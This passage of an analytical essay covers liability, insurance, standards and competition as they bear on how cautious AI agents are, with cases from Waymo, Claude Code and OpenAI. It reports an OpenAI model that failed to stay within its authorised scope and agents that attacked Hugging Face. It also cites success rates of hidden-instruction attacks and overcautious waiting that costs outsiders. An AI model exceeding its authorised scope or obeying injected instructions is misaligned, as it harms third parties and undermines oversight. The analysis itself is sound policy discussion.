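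Holding operators liable only for accidents can also make agents too cautious. Suppose that moving through a junction exposes the operator to an expected liability of 2, while waiting causes a loss of 1 to the operator and 20 to everyone else. The operator's car will wait, causing a total loss of 21 to avoid an expected loss of 2. Something like this may have happened in San Francisco, where Waymo would have been responsible for a collision but the delays largely affected others.

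Insurance spreads the cost of rare accidents, and it can give buyers a reason to choose carefully if the insurer can tell the agents apart. If it can't, and half of its customers use each agent, it has to charge everyone about 27. Customers are then still 5 better off with the bold agent, so they switch to it and the premium climbs towards 50.

A buyer could work out from experience which agent it has. The bold agent has an accident about every ten days, so it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through a month without one. If accidents were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more damaging, every other figure in the example would stay the same, but a single buyer would need 82 years to learn what it could otherwise learn in a month. An insurer with a thousand customers could still learn it in a month by pooling their records, which is a good reason to require companies to report accidents.

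**Common standards** put the same limit on every developer, so a careful one doesn't lose customers to a bold one. A ceiling of one accident in 5,000 tasks would remove the bold agent from the market. Standards can also limit the burden that caution puts on other people. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote assistants for catastrophic failures. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the regulator to investigate how companies use remote assistants. At the San Francisco hearing, a city supervisor said the law allows 30 seconds for answering emergency services and contrasted this with the 50 minutes he had just heard about.

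Anthropic argues against standards that require people to approve every action, saying they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the experiment with planted commands supports its argument. A standard that required catching a minimum share of dangerous commands would be harder to satisfy with approval prompts that nobody reads.

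Regulators can also make the operator bear the cost of risk. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Losing every freeway trip in the state probably costs Waymo much more than any one of those encounters did.

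### Whether competition erodes caution

The market example suggests that developers will make their agents bolder when buyers bear little of the damage. Some people claim more broadly that competition reduces every kind of caution. Testing that claim requires separating a company's caution about releasing an agent from the agent's caution when it acts, because a company can spend a year testing an agent that never consults anyone or rush out one that asks before every step.

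Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the clearest evidence for the claim. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This policy makes the company's caution explicitly depend on its rivals. But the pledge concerned what Anthropic would develop, and removing it didn't change how often Claude Code asks for permission.

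However, competition didn't stop OpenAI from holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, even though rivals were releasing new models every few weeks. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the company shelved a public release planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The company made up for the agent's lack of caution by withholding it. The decision may still fit the market example, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and the company could expect to bear more of the blame for another incident. One shelved release also doesn't show that OpenAI will wait as long the next time.

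Waymo's update concerns how cautiously its cars act. The company said it would let them cross dark intersections "more decisively", though they still treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The reason Waymo gave was a backlog of requests, and the complaints came from the city rather than from customers choosing a faster taxi. A company with no rivals would have had the same reason to make the change, so the update is weak evidence that competition is eroding Waymo's standards as Tesla and Zoox expand.

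Claude Code's auto mode is harder to classify as more or less cautious, because it asks fewer questions but blocks dangerous commands more often. Anthropic advertises that business customers who use it complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), though keener users may also be more likely to adopt it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

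These cases support the narrower claim that competition pushes developers to reduce caution when it costs them sales and mainly protects outsiders. This pressure is weaker when customers want the caution, or when removing it would cost the developer more than it gains.

### Whether buyers pay for reliability

If buyers valued reliability, developers would have a reason to compete on it, and some do. When Anthropic announced auto mode, it published a comparison it had commissioned of how models withstand attacks that use hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and the results need independent confirmation because Anthropic paid for the comparison. But Anthropic evidently thought customers would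 care about the result.

Companies also give up speed for control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. That much supervision costs money. Companies may accept this because they want reliability, or only because the agents couldn't yet manage longer jobs.

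Individual programmers often choose speed. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The market example doesn't readily explain this, because programmers bear much of the damage when an agent wrecks their own work. They may think accidents are rarer than they are, or keep backups that let them recover easily from most accidents. Or they may have noticed that the permission prompts rarely stop anything dangerous.

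None of these figures measures what buyers would pay for a more careful agent. In the market example, a buyer who bears half the damage should pay up to an extra 17.6 task-values a day for one. A developer could test this by offering two versions of the same agent, with measured accident rates and different prices, to customers who would bear different shares of the damage.
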